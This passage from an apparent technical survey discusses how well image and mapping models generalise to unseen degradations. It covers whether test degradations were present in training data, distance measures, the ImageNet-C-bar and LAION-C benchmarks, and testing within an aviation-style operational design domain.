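In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) present an add-on for the software that a self-driving car uses to turn images from six cameras into a map of the road seen from above. They trained the add-on on five types of degradation and reported results for five other types in separate tables, each at three levels.

| Trained | Held out | Possible relationship |
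|---|---|---|
| Two attacks (FGSM, PGD) | A third attack (C&W) | All search for harmful small changes |
| Brightening | Darkening | Both multiply pixel values by a factor |
| Fog | Snow | Both obscure the view |
| Lost frames (a camera shows another camera's picture) | Camera crash (a camera goes black) | Both remove some of the six views |
| – | Gaussian noise | None obvious |

The score is the overlap measure used for PGE-SAM, applied here to the predicted and true positions of vehicles. The table below gives the drop from the clean score for four mapping systems, without and with the add-on.

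| Mapping system | Drop on trained types | Drop on held-out types |
|---|---|---|
| LSS | 23.1 → 4.3 | 23.9 → 4.5 |
| SimpleBEV | 40.2 → 23.1 | 39.7 → 22.8 |
| GaussianLSS | 26.7 → 11.6 | 28.8 → 11.5 |
| BEVFormer | 23.3 → 8.2 | 22.2 → 7.5 |

With the add-on, the two drops are almost equal for every system. Four of the five held-out types resemble a type used in training, and darkening is arguably the same operation as brightening with a different setting. But resemblance can't explain the whole result, because the add-on helped as much with Gaussian noise, which resembles none of the trained types. On LSS, it raised the score under noise from 8.6 to 28.3.

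The add-on's design is a better explanation. The add-on first predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, without using the current pictures. It then uses that prediction to select the information in the damaged pictures that agrees with it. This method requires little information about the damage. On LSS, the add-on's scores for all seven natural types at all three levels are between 28.2 and 28.5, even with four of the six cameras black. The prediction step alone scored 26.7 on the trained types, compared with 29.0 for the full add-on.

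Zhuo and colleagues also ran sequences in which every frame was damaged. After 50 consecutive noisy frames, with each repaired map feeding the next prediction, the score on LSS was still 27.8. Some information must therefore come from the damaged frames, and not only from a clean earlier frame.

SimpleBEV's drops were equal on both sets but still large, at about 23 points, because the add-on brought its score back to roughly 33 whatever the damage, compared with a clean score of 56. The evidence for generalisation is strong for this kind of system, but it wouldn't apply to a classifier that gets a single photograph and has no earlier frame to use.

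### Why some training transfers

For models that have to work from a single image, there are three main explanations of what training on a degradation teaches. They predict different results on new types of degradation.

A model may learn to correct for one specific property of the damage it was trained on. Mu and Gilmer describe a digit recogniser trained against attacks. Nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and earlier researchers had found that this network in effect rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of about 0.5. An attacker who may change each pixel only a little can't push a black pixel past 0.5, so rounding removes the attack. But if the whole image gets brighter, the black background can cross the threshold and turn white. The network scored 44.6% on brightened digits, while an ordinary network scored 97.3%. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural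 Consequence of Test Error in Noise* also reports that an adversarially trained digit recogniser did worse than an ordinary one on other kinds of noise.

Something similar could explain the failure to generalise between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces uniform noise, because the errors are limited in size and tend to cancel. Under salt-and-pepper noise, it is better to ignore the black and white pixels and use the rest. A network that has learned only one of these methods will also apply it to the other type of noise, for which it is poorly suited.

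A second explanation is based on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Outlines of large objects are mostly low-frequency, while fur and fine print are high-frequency. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noise would then learn to rely on coarse structure. This should help with blur, pixelation and compression, which also destroy fine detail, but not with fog or low contrast, which weaken coarse structure too. Rusak and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues that links the frequency content of degradations to the robustness of differently trained classifiers.

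Third, the model may become like the generalist in the earlier Bayes example, which relied on features that survive most kinds of damage. Its advantage should then appear on almost every type of degradation, including fog.

| What noise training teaches | Other noise | Blur, pixelation, JPEG | Fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| To undo one statistic | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| To rely on coarse structure | Gain | Gain | No gain, perhaps a loss |
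| To use features that survive most damage | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Observed in ResNet-50 (σ = 0.5) | 33 points on impulse noise | 4 to 11 points | −2 and 0 points |

ResNet-50's results match the second row, as do those of its adversarially trained version, which has small drops on compression and pixelation and very large ones on fog and contrast. The results for Geirhos and colleagues' networks are closer to the first row, at least on noise. These explanations can all be right for different models, and which one applies may depend on the strength of the training noise.

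Changing the pattern of the training noise gives a more direct check. Rusak and colleagues trained one network on learned noise that was independent at every pixel, and another on learned noise that formed clumps of up to 3 by 3 pixels. Accuracy on snow was 36% with independent noise and 39% with clumps. They attribute the difference to the clumps looking like snow. Accuracy on fog was 44% with both. Of these two types, only snow benefited from the clumps, as one would expect if the extra gain came from coverage.

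The best evidence for the third explanation comes from training on stylised images, which software has repainted in the style of randomly chosen pictures. Repainting changes an object's texture but keeps its shape, so a network has to rely more on shape to label the image correctly. Rusak and colleagues compared a network trained on stylised images with one trained on both stylised images and Gaussian noise.

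| Test type | Clean training | Gaussian noise | Stylised images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 41 | 48 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 47 | 57 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 43 | 53 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 | 41 |

Training on stylised images and noise together raised accuracy on fog by 11 points and on contrast by 14, although noise alone had helped with neither. Reliance on shape might predict this result, but reliance on coarse structure doesn't. The gain varied with the type of noise. When combined with stylised images, independent learned noise gave 49% on fog and 47% on contrast, while clumped noise gave 55% and 49%. Stylising a photograph can also change its colours and contrast, so the training images may have covered part of the contrast test. Applying only those colour and contrast changes, while keeping the original textures, could separate the effect of shape from that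 of coverage.

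## Deciding whether a degradation was in the training data

Evaluators usually decide whether a degradation type is unseen by comparing the names of the test degradations with those used in training. This can go wrong because the training data may contain something very similar under another name, or under no name at all. For example, training on stylised images may prepare a network for low contrast, even if it was never trained on a degradation called contrast.

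### Held-out types with close relatives

*BIRD*, the method for passing robustness from one model to another, is hard to classify. A small teacher network first learns to handle the 15 test types of ImageNet-C. A student network then trains only on clean images, learning to organise its internal representations of them as the teacher does. The researchers test the student on ImageNet-C's four extra types, which neither network trained on.

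| Held-out type | Closest types in the teacher's training | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | All change pixels at random, and shot noise, like speckle noise, is stronger in bright areas |
| Gaussian blur | Defocus blur | Both replace each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood |
| Spatter | Snow and frost | All put something between the camera and the scene |
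| Saturation | Brightness and contrast | All change colour values across the whole image |

One student, a ResNet-18, learned to sort small photographs into 100 categories with a teacher trained on only ten other categories. The method raised the student's accuracy over clean and degraded test images together from 52.0% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.0% to 73.9%. Across three student architectures, it closed about a third of the gap to students trained directly on degraded images.

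Whether this is generalisation to unseen degradation depends on what counts as the student's training corpus. If only its own images count, all 19 types are unseen. But the student also learned from the teacher, which learned from 15 types of degradation, so those types belong in the corpus too. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur then have close equivalents in the corpus, so the student's results on them are in-corpus. Spatter and saturation are harder to classify. Mintun and colleagues note in a footnote that ImageNet-C's spare types resemble its test types and would not work well as an independent check.

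Models already trained for *BIRD* may be enough to settle part of this. In another experiment, *BIRD* trained 144 teachers on different random selections of ImageNet-C types. If students still improved on speckle noise when their teachers had not trained on any type of noise, the gain would be much better evidence of generalisation.

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) has the same problem in reverse. It trains networks on images with Gaussian blur and tests them on the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, four of which are blurs. The paper reports "no conflict" because Gaussian blur isn't one of the 15, but defocus blur, which is, differs from it mainly in how it weights neighbouring pixels. The method also reduced errors on most of the other types, so blur training probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the blur results need to be reported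 separately.

### A distance between degradations

Mintun and colleagues replaced the comparison of names with a measurement. They start by describing any change to an image, whether developers use it in training or evaluators use it in a test, as a list of numbers called a feature vector:

1. Take an image classifier trained with only the default augmentation for its task.
2. Show it an image x and record the values in its last hidden layer, written f̂(x).
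3. Apply the change t to the image, show the classifier the result and record f̂(t(x)).
4. Subtract the first set of values from the second.
5. Repeat this for a fixed random sample of images and average the differences.

In symbols, the feature vector of the change t is

f(t) = E[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

where E is the average over the sample of images. The distance between two changes is the ordinary straight-line distance between their feature vectors. Two changes are therefore close if they shift the classifier's internal values in a similar way, even if they alter different pixels.

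Comparing a test degradation with a whole training scheme takes another step, because a scheme can produce thousands of different changes. Averaging the feature vectors of all these changes and measuring the distance from that average to the test degradation fails, and Mintun and colleagues show why with a simple experiment. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise.

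If a share p of the training changes is impulse noise, the distance between the averages is

(1 − p) × ‖f(noise) − f(blur)‖

where each f is the average feature vector for that type and ‖ ‖ means length. With 10% noise, this distance is 90% of what it would be with no noise at all, so the training data looks almost irrelevant to the test. But the network's error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noise was close to zero. Mintun and colleagues expected this because networks can often memorise rare training examples, so a small share of noisy images is enough.

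They therefore measure the distance to the nearest training change instead of the average one. This is the minimal sample distance:

d(training, test) = min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖, over all a in A

A is a random sample of the changes that the training scheme produces, and E[f(c)] is the average feature vector of the test degradation. In their main experiments, they drew 100,000 training changes and averaged over 100 versions of the test degradation. Even if only one training change in a thousand were impulse noise, the sample would contain about 100 examples of it, and the minimal distance would stay small.

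### Does the distance predict errors?

To check the measure, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic image operations, five that move or distort the image and four that change its colours. Including or leaving out each operation gives 2⁹ = 512 training schemes. For each scheme, they calculated the minimal sample distance to each of 15 degradations and compared it with the error of a small network trained with that scheme. They used CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results for each degradation over five levels.

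The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 types. It is 1 if sorting the schemes by distance gives the same order as sorting them by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Rank correlation | Types of degradation |
|---|---|
| 0.83 to 0.90 | Impulse noise, motion blur, shot noise, defocus blur |
| 0.76 to 0.77 | Zoom blur, elastic stretching, Gaussian noise |
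| 0.65 to 0.69 | Frosted-glass blur, fog, frost, contrast, snow |
| 0.27 to 0.35 | Pixelation, JPEG compression, brightness |

Some similarities are easy to miss from the names. Solarising, one of the nine operations, inverts the bright parts of an image. Schemes that include it are much closer to impulse noise, because both can put bright pixels where there were none.

These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the lower error. A scheme with more operations is likely to come closer to every degradation, but it might also help for another reason, such as making the network less likely to overfit. Mintun and colleagues ran a further experiment that gives stronger evidence. They used AugMix, which mixes altered copies of an image and normally produces about five million different changes during training. They restricted it to small fixed subsets of these changes, which they chose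 in three ways.

About 1,000 changes chosen at random were enough to match ordinary AugMix. About 100 were enough to beat it when they were the changes closest to the test degradations, but only by about one point. Choosing the most distant changes instead made the result about five points worse. All of these changes came from the same method, so the difference is probably due to how similar they were to the test degradations.

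This suggests that how often a degradation appears in the training data matters less for coverage than whether anything close to it appears at all. A developer who remembers that the augmentation software included a little blur should count blur as covered.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentation helps mainly with degradations similar to those used in training, its benefit should shrink on dissimilar ones. Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, written as ImageNet-C with a bar over the C. They needed degradations that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but no harder. Stronger damage tends to be less similar, so selecting for dissimilarity alone would probably have picked the most badly damaged images.

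They built it as follows:

1. Write 30 new types of degradation based on common image filters and noise patterns, each at ten strengths that leave the image recognisable to people.
2. Assemble candidate benchmarks of ten types at five strengths each. Keep only those on which an ordinary network's average error is within one point of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For every type and strength in a candidate, find the distance to the nearest type and level in ImageNet-C, then average these distances.
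4. After sampling 100,000 candidates, rank the 30 types by how much they add to the average distance, and keep the top ten.

Step 3 measures distances between averages, which is reasonable here because each side is a single degradation, not a broad mixture. The ten chosen types include checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and a distortion like that of light passing through water. Mintun and colleagues settled the selection method before looking at any augmentation method's scores, so they couldn't pick types on which those methods did badly.

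The table gives ResNet-50's error after different kinds of training. The learned noise is Rusak and colleagues' clumped version, and DeepAugment alters images by disturbing the internal values of another network. The last three rows come from models that other groups trained with different settings, so the rise in error within each row is more informative than small differences between rows.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Rise in points |
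|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment (an automatically chosen mix of standard operations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 3.2 |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 3.4 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise pasted in patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 7.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 4.4 |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 5.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 7.3 |

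Every augmentation method did worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while ordinary training did slightly better. AugMix and Patch Gaussian did equally well on ImageNet-C but were more than four points apart on ImageNet-C-bar, where Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage over ordinary training. AutoAugment's small rise in error is less impressive than it looks, because its advantage on ImageNet-C was only three points.

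The augmentation methods probably did worse on the new benchmark because its degradations were less similar to their training, rather than because it is harder for any robust model. Mintun and colleagues checked this by testing five models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as larger training sets or different architectures. Three had lower errors on the new benchmark, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two had errors only 0.1 and 1.1 points higher.

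### Where the measure fails

The correlations show that the measure is weak for pixelation, JPEG compression and brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it fails for brightness because brightness is a single simple property that varies a lot between ordinary photographs, so an average over many images may represent it poorly. The failure for fog is narrower. The correlation across the 512 schemes is 0.68, but fog's distance from AutoAugment doesn't predict AutoAugment's error on it.

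The measure can also fail to detect that two corruptions are similar. Blue-noise sample, one of the ten types in ImageNet-C-bar, scatters changed pixels over the image much as impulse noise does. The measure still put it far from everything in ImageNet-C, perhaps because it scatters dark pixels while impulse noise adds bright ones. Every augmentation method reduced the error on blue-noise sample, and the learned noise, for example, reduced it from 68.6% to 35.8%. A team that relied on the measure alone would have reported this as strong generalisation to an unseen type.

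Removing two types of degradation can therefore change the conclusion. Without blue-noise sample and the checkerboard, the errors of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian are 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix still has a lower error, 54.3%, so it keeps some of its benefit on the other eight types. The best model in the table, which combines DeepAugment and AugMix, improved by 31 points on a pattern with a single spatial frequency but by only about 2 on inverse sparkles.

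Mintun and colleagues accept that some generalisation occurs. AugMix and DeepAugment still beat ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar, and the methods that use a wider variety of changes kept more of their benefit. Mintun and colleagues think broad augmentation can work because a simple operation often helps with several complicated degradations that look like it, and adding unrelated operations does little harm. On this explanation, some training operation must still resemble the degradation, but developers don't need to know the exact degradation in advance.

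The measure also has no cut-off beyond which a type counts as unseen. A team could set one by measuring pairs whose relationship it already understands. For example, if Gaussian and uniform noise are known to be close, a test type no further from the training data than they are from each other should count as covered. The team would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the test scores, and it would still need to check large distances by eye, as the blue-noise sample shows.

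### Blur and compression on the web

Such measurements need a list of the changes made to the training images, or a sample of the images themselves. Few people have either for models trained on huge web datasets. Even when the data is public, as with LAION, nobody can look through hundreds of millions of images.

Blur and JPEG compression are almost certainly in training data collected from the web. People upload photographs that are out of focus or taken in fog, and most photographs online are already compressed. Li and colleagues therefore built the *LAION-C* benchmark from six artificial types of degradation that they expected to be very rare online.

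| Type | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes, such as circles and stars |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs over the image |
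| Luminance checkerboard | Makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker |

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that these degradation types are newer to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. The first is a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C degradations and related terms. The matches show that the ImageNet-C types are familiar, but they don't show that the new types are unfamiliar. Captions also rarely mention image quality, so a degradation may be present in LAION even if a search for its name finds nothing.

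They also found that the average accuracy of the models they tested stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C. On LAION-C, average accuracy was much lower, and accuracy varied much more between models.

The third kind of evidence is a distance between whole datasets, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A trained network describes every image in two datasets with a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages (μ) and the spreads (Σ) of these numbers:

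FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The degradations in LAION-C are therefore further from a typical web image than those in ImageNet-C.

However, this is another distance between averages, so it has the weakness that the mixing experiment exposed. Mosaics and glitch art exist online. If one web image in 1,000 were a photographic mosaic, the average would hardly change, but a dataset of 400 million images would contain 400,000 mosaics, which could be enough to learn from. The distance to the nearest few training images would be a better guide than the FID to whether the training data contained anything similar.

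### Is a hard degradation a new one?

Using difficulty as evidence of novelty is partly circular. Li and colleagues argue that if models solve a test almost perfectly, either they generalise very well or the test isn't new, and that a much harder test is probably newer. But evaluators want to know whether models fail on new degradations. If they use failure to decide which degradations are new, they will always find that models struggle with new ones.

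The same reasoning works against models that succeed. One web-trained model scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, so judging by difficulty would make the checkerboard count as familiar to that model, although it is about as artificial as the other five types. If a model truly generalised, every test would count as familiar to it.

A degradation can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to training. Li and colleagues set the levels so that either people or a mid-sized vision model would be guessing at the highest one. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest. Training directly on the six types recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the images still contain usable information. But a model can also do badly on a degradation that was rare in its training data.

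Comparison with models trained on known data can help separate a degradation's novelty from its difficulty. Suppose blur and mosaics are equally hard for a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. If a web-trained model then handles blur much better than mosaics, it has probably learned about blur from the web. Mintun and colleagues similarly matched the difficulty of their two benchmarks for an ordinary network. LAION-C is also hard for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, which scored 19.9%, where guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25%. Some of the benchmark's difficulty therefore does not depend on what is on the web.

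### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels.

| Type | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
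| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three types and beat them easily on the other three. Averaged over all six, the best single model scored 67.5% and the best people scored 55.2%. In Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiments, by contrast, people did far better than networks on noise that the networks hadn't trained on.

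The close results are less certain than they look in the table. Each person completed 300 trials on each of two types, so each type had only about six people. A score near 55% from 300 trials also has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. The mosaic result could easily be a tie, but the gaps on shapes, stickers and the checkerboard are far too large to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues see these results as reassuring evidence that models now cope better with unexpected inputs. That is plausible, but they also suggest that masked image modelling, a training method that hides parts of each image and has the model predict what is missing, could explain the good results on partly covered images. If so, the models were trained on images resembling those covered by stickers and shapes, but a search of the original images would not reveal this.

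The scores only partly support this explanation. The best models on both types of covering belong to the EVA family, which is trained with masked image modelling. But BEiT-v2 models are also trained this way, and the larger of the two scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on shapes. Li and colleagues also point out that some models seem to recognise heavily covered objects from the visible background. Water is a useful cue for identifying a boat, but a model that relies on it may not have learned to recognise the boat itself when stickers cover it.

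### Similar images and similar styles

Research on CLIP, an image-and-text model, shows how difficult it is to remove familiar material from a web dataset. The research covers drawings and paintings rather than degradations, but the problem is the same. Because the web is full of sketches, CLIP's good performance on sketches of objects may not be generalisation from photographs.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured how close each test image was to its nearest neighbour in the training data, LAION. On a test set of sketches, CLIP was right 35% of the time when the nearest training image was quite different, and up to 69% of the time when the training data contained a near copy. About 3% of the sketches had near copies in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet.

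They then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet image was, and trained CLIP again on the rest. Its accuracy fell only slightly on most of the tests, though it should have fallen sharply if close matches explained its success. They concluded that similarity between training and test images couldn't fully explain CLIP's performance.

A second study by an overlapping group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found a gap in this argument. Removing copies of test images leaves other images in the same style. For example, removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog still leaves millions of other sketches. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings and other renditions, and applied the classifiers to the first study's dataset.

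Under a strict setting, at least 7.9% of the images were renditions before the removal and 6.4% after. Their number fell from about 16 million to 12 million, so roughly three quarters remained. CLIP did markedly worse on renditions when the researchers trained it on 57 million images that their classifier had identified as natural. A large part of its earlier success had therefore come from seeing drawings in training.

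A developer who removes every near copy of a blurred test photograph hasn't removed blur from the training data. To do that, the developer would need to find and remove all blurred images, which takes a reliable blur detector and a decision about how much blur counts.

### New data from a familiar source

Evaluators sometimes try to avoid the problem by collecting test data after the model's release. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 programs that forecast the next values in a series of measurements, using data from 2026 that didn't exist when developers released the models. Six of the programs were pretrained on large collections of series.

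The pretrained models did best on visits to Wikipedia pages. On weekly visits, the best pretrained model had 28% less error than the best classical method. On electricity data, a simple classical method had the lowest error. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither regular seasonal patterns nor randomness in the data explained these differences. They then noticed that Wikipedia visits make up most of the disclosed training data of one model family, TimesFM.

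To check whether Wikipedia visits suit pretrained models in general, the researchers compared TimesFM with Chronos, another pretrained family, on the same series, so that any difficulty in the data would affect both. When they ranked the six pretrained models on each series, TimesFM placed 0.53 ranks better than Chronos on Wikipedia but only 0.09 better elsewhere. This suggests that TimesFM benefited from having learned how Wikipedia visits usually behave, although it couldn't have memorised the 2026 figures.

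The effect is modest, and the researchers call it an association, not a demonstrated cause. The evidence comes from one training collection and one matching source, and TimesFM could be better at Wikipedia data for some other reason. Still, the same point applies to images. If an evaluator takes new photographs today and applies motion blur to them, no existing model has been trained on those photographs, but some have been trained on images with motion blur.

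### When to write "unknown"

An evaluator can sort most test degradations by working through these steps:

1. List everything the model learned from, including pretraining images, fine-tuning images, augmentation, any teacher model, and any masking or noise that the training method adds.
2. Look for the test degradation and anything with a similar effect, whatever its name.
3. If there is a close equivalent, label the degradation "covered".
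4. If the list is complete and a careful check finds nothing close, label it "unseen".
5. In every other case, label it "unknown".

The fifth step is needed because finding a degradation in the training data is much easier than proving its absence. Although one search can establish that LAION contains blur, ruling out mosaics is impractical. If the training corpus is secret, an outsider can't complete even the first step.

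| Test | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise on a *BIRD* student | Covered | The teacher trained on three similar noises |
| Spatter on a *BIRD* student | Unknown | Snow and frost are similar, but perhaps not similar enough |
| Motion blur on the invented classifier | Unseen | The team knows all the training data, and it contains only clean and noisy images |
| JPEG compression on a model trained on LAION | Covered | Compressed images are easy to find in LAION |
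| Mosaic on a model trained on LAION | Unknown | The type is unusual, but nobody has shown that it is absent |
| Stickers on an EVA model | Unknown | Masked training may have had a similar effect |

Calling an unknown degradation "unseen" can greatly exaggerate what a good score shows. In the earlier Bayes example, a pass on an unseen type raised the chance that a model was a generalist from 25% to 70%. Let q be the chance that the type was in fact covered, and assume that a pass on a covered type is as likely as a pass at an interior level. The pass probabilities become

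Generalist: 0.97q + 0.70(1 − q)

Specialist: 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q)

| Chance that the type was covered | Chance of a generalist after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 27% |

Even a 10% chance of coverage noticeably weakens the evidence, and a 50% chance removes most of its value. These figures are illustrative, like the original ones, but they show why an evaluator should report how likely coverage is if there is any basis for estimating it.

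A poor score is useful even when we can't tell whether the degradation was in the training data. Suppose the invented classifier's team had started from a model trained on undisclosed web data and still measured a 35-point drop on motion blur. They couldn't say whether the training data included motion blur, but they would know not to rely on the classifier when the camera moves.

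## When testing inside the range is enough

A test at a held-out noise level reveals little about motion blur, but this doesn't matter to a team whose images will never have motion blur. Suppose the invented classifier's team uses it to sort fruit, with the camera bolted above a tray where the fruit lies still and the lighting never changes. The only degradation is sensor noise, which rises from σ = 0.05 when the camera is cold to 0.20 when it is hot. The 35-point drop on motion blur is then irrelevant, and the team's best plan is to train on the whole noise interval and check accuracy throughout it.

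People who favour this approach treat robustness as a specification to verify. In their view, failing in conditions it will never meet doesn't make a model defective, just as being unable to carry forty tonnes doesn't make a bridge with a ten-tonne limit defective. They want evidence that the model has no weak spot inside the stated limits.

### What the aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency builds its guidance on machine learning around such limits. Its concept paper (EASA, 2024) asks developers to define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a machine-learning component has to work. An ODD is a list of parameters with a range for each. The parameters can include sensor properties, such as a camera's contrast or vibration blur, and one parameter's range can depend on another's value. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization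 for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) contrasts this data-focused approach with that of self-driving car developers, who define the ODD through driving scenarios.

EASA then asks for several kinds of evidence:

- Experts have reviewed whether the parameters and their ranges are correct and complete.
- The test data covers the whole ODD and, in safety-related uses, shares no data point with the training data. One suggested check divides the ODD into boxes and counts the data points in each.
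- The developers have measured performance for all pairs of ODD parameters.
- The model's output stays stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD.
- The system can check during use whether its inputs are still inside the ODD.

However, EASA doesn't treat tests inside the ODD as sufficient. Its robustness objective also calls for adversarial test cases and test cases outside the ODD. The concept paper isn't definitive guidance, and EASA has since published more detailed specifications for public comment.

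In the suggested check, the developer chooses the size of the boxes. If the boxes are too large, the model can fail in part of a box that the developer counts as covered.

### How close together the levels must be

The right spacing depends on how fast the score can change. Suppose it changes by at most L points per unit of level, and neighbouring test levels are w apart. Every level between them is then within w/2 of a tested one, so its score differs from the score at the nearest tested level by at most

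L × w / 2

Suppose the fruit sorter's accuracy changes by at most one point for each 0.01 change in σ, so L is 100. To know the accuracy to within one point at every noise level from 0.05 to 0.20, the team needs to test levels no more than 0.02 apart, which takes nine levels. If L is 300, the team needs 24 levels.

The scores at the two ends of a gap also set a floor for everything between them. If they are a and b, no score in the gap can be lower than

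(a + b − L × w) / 2

With L = 100, the scores of 86% at σ = 0.10 and 81% at σ = 0.20 guarantee a score of at least 78.5% at every σ between them. Adding the score of 84% at σ = 0.15 raises the guarantee to 80%. The result at σ = 0.15 is useful here, though it was nearly worthless as evidence of generalisation, because the team now wants to know only about this interval.

Nobody knows L. Measured scores can show that a guess is too low, but not that it is high enough. For the denoising network trained on levels 20 and 60, the scores at those two levels suggest a change of about 0.13 dB per unit of noise, but between levels 20 and 30 the score fell by 0.85 dB per unit. A sensible precaution is to halve the spacing and check whether the new scores are within the range the assumed L allows. If they aren't, the team needs a larger L and more levels.

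Each score must also be based on enough photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error is 2.3 points, which is too large for the precision that the close spacing was meant to provide. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 5,200 photographs per level.

### Sampling a continuous range

An evaluator can also avoid fixed levels altogether. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, draw the strength of each degradation at random from its full range. They then measure the damage to each picture with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visible information in the original survives. The visual change is

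v = max(0, 1 − VIF)

which is 0 for an untouched picture and 1 when no visual information is left. The same setting can hurt a dark photograph and a bright one by different amounts, so v describes the damage better than the setting does.

The evaluation has five steps:

1. Pick an image and a strength at random, and apply the degradation.
2. Calculate v for the result, and repeat for many images.
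3. Group the images by v and find the model's accuracy in each group.
4. Fit a smooth curve through these accuracies that never rises as v increases.
5. Take the area under the curve from v = 0 to v = 1. This is the average accuracy if every amount of visual change is equally common.

Shen and colleagues compared the range covered by their test images with the range covered by ImageNet-C's five presets. They split the scale of v into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images.

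| Degradation | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by continuous sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 33% | 95% |

For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with v below 0.5, so it leaves out the mild noise that a fairly good camera would produce. This omission can change which model looks better. A network trained on stylised images, SIN, beat a related network, SIN_IN_IN, on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but scored lower on average over the continuous range. A team choosing a model for mild noise could have picked the wrong one.

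Continuous sampling also made models look worse compared with people. Shen and colleagues collected answers from 7,718 participants, who had 200 milliseconds per picture, as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. Under Gaussian noise, no model they tested matched people's accuracy over the whole range, although three were more accurate than people when v was above about 0.85.

Shen and colleagues closed part of the gap by fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 ImageNet photographs degraded at continuous strengths. The model's average accuracy rose from 43% to 58% on frost and from 47% to 65% on frosted-glass blur. These are in-corpus gains, since the tests used the same types of degradation as the training, but they are the gains that matter to a team that knows its conditions of use.

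The method can miss hidden failures for two reasons. The fitted curve can't rise again after a fall, so it would smooth over a dip like the one at levels 30 and 40 in the denoising network. The area under the curve is an average, which can be good even if the model does badly in the middle of the range. A team that has to guarantee performance throughout a range should look at the raw accuracy in each group and report the lowest. VIF also doesn't suit geometric changes such as rotation, which would need another scale.

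### Combinations of conditions

The fruit sorter's images have only one kind of degradation. A single picture from an outdoor camera might combine noise, blur, fog, low light and compression. Five levels of each give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and testing each combination on 1,000 photographs would take over three million tests.

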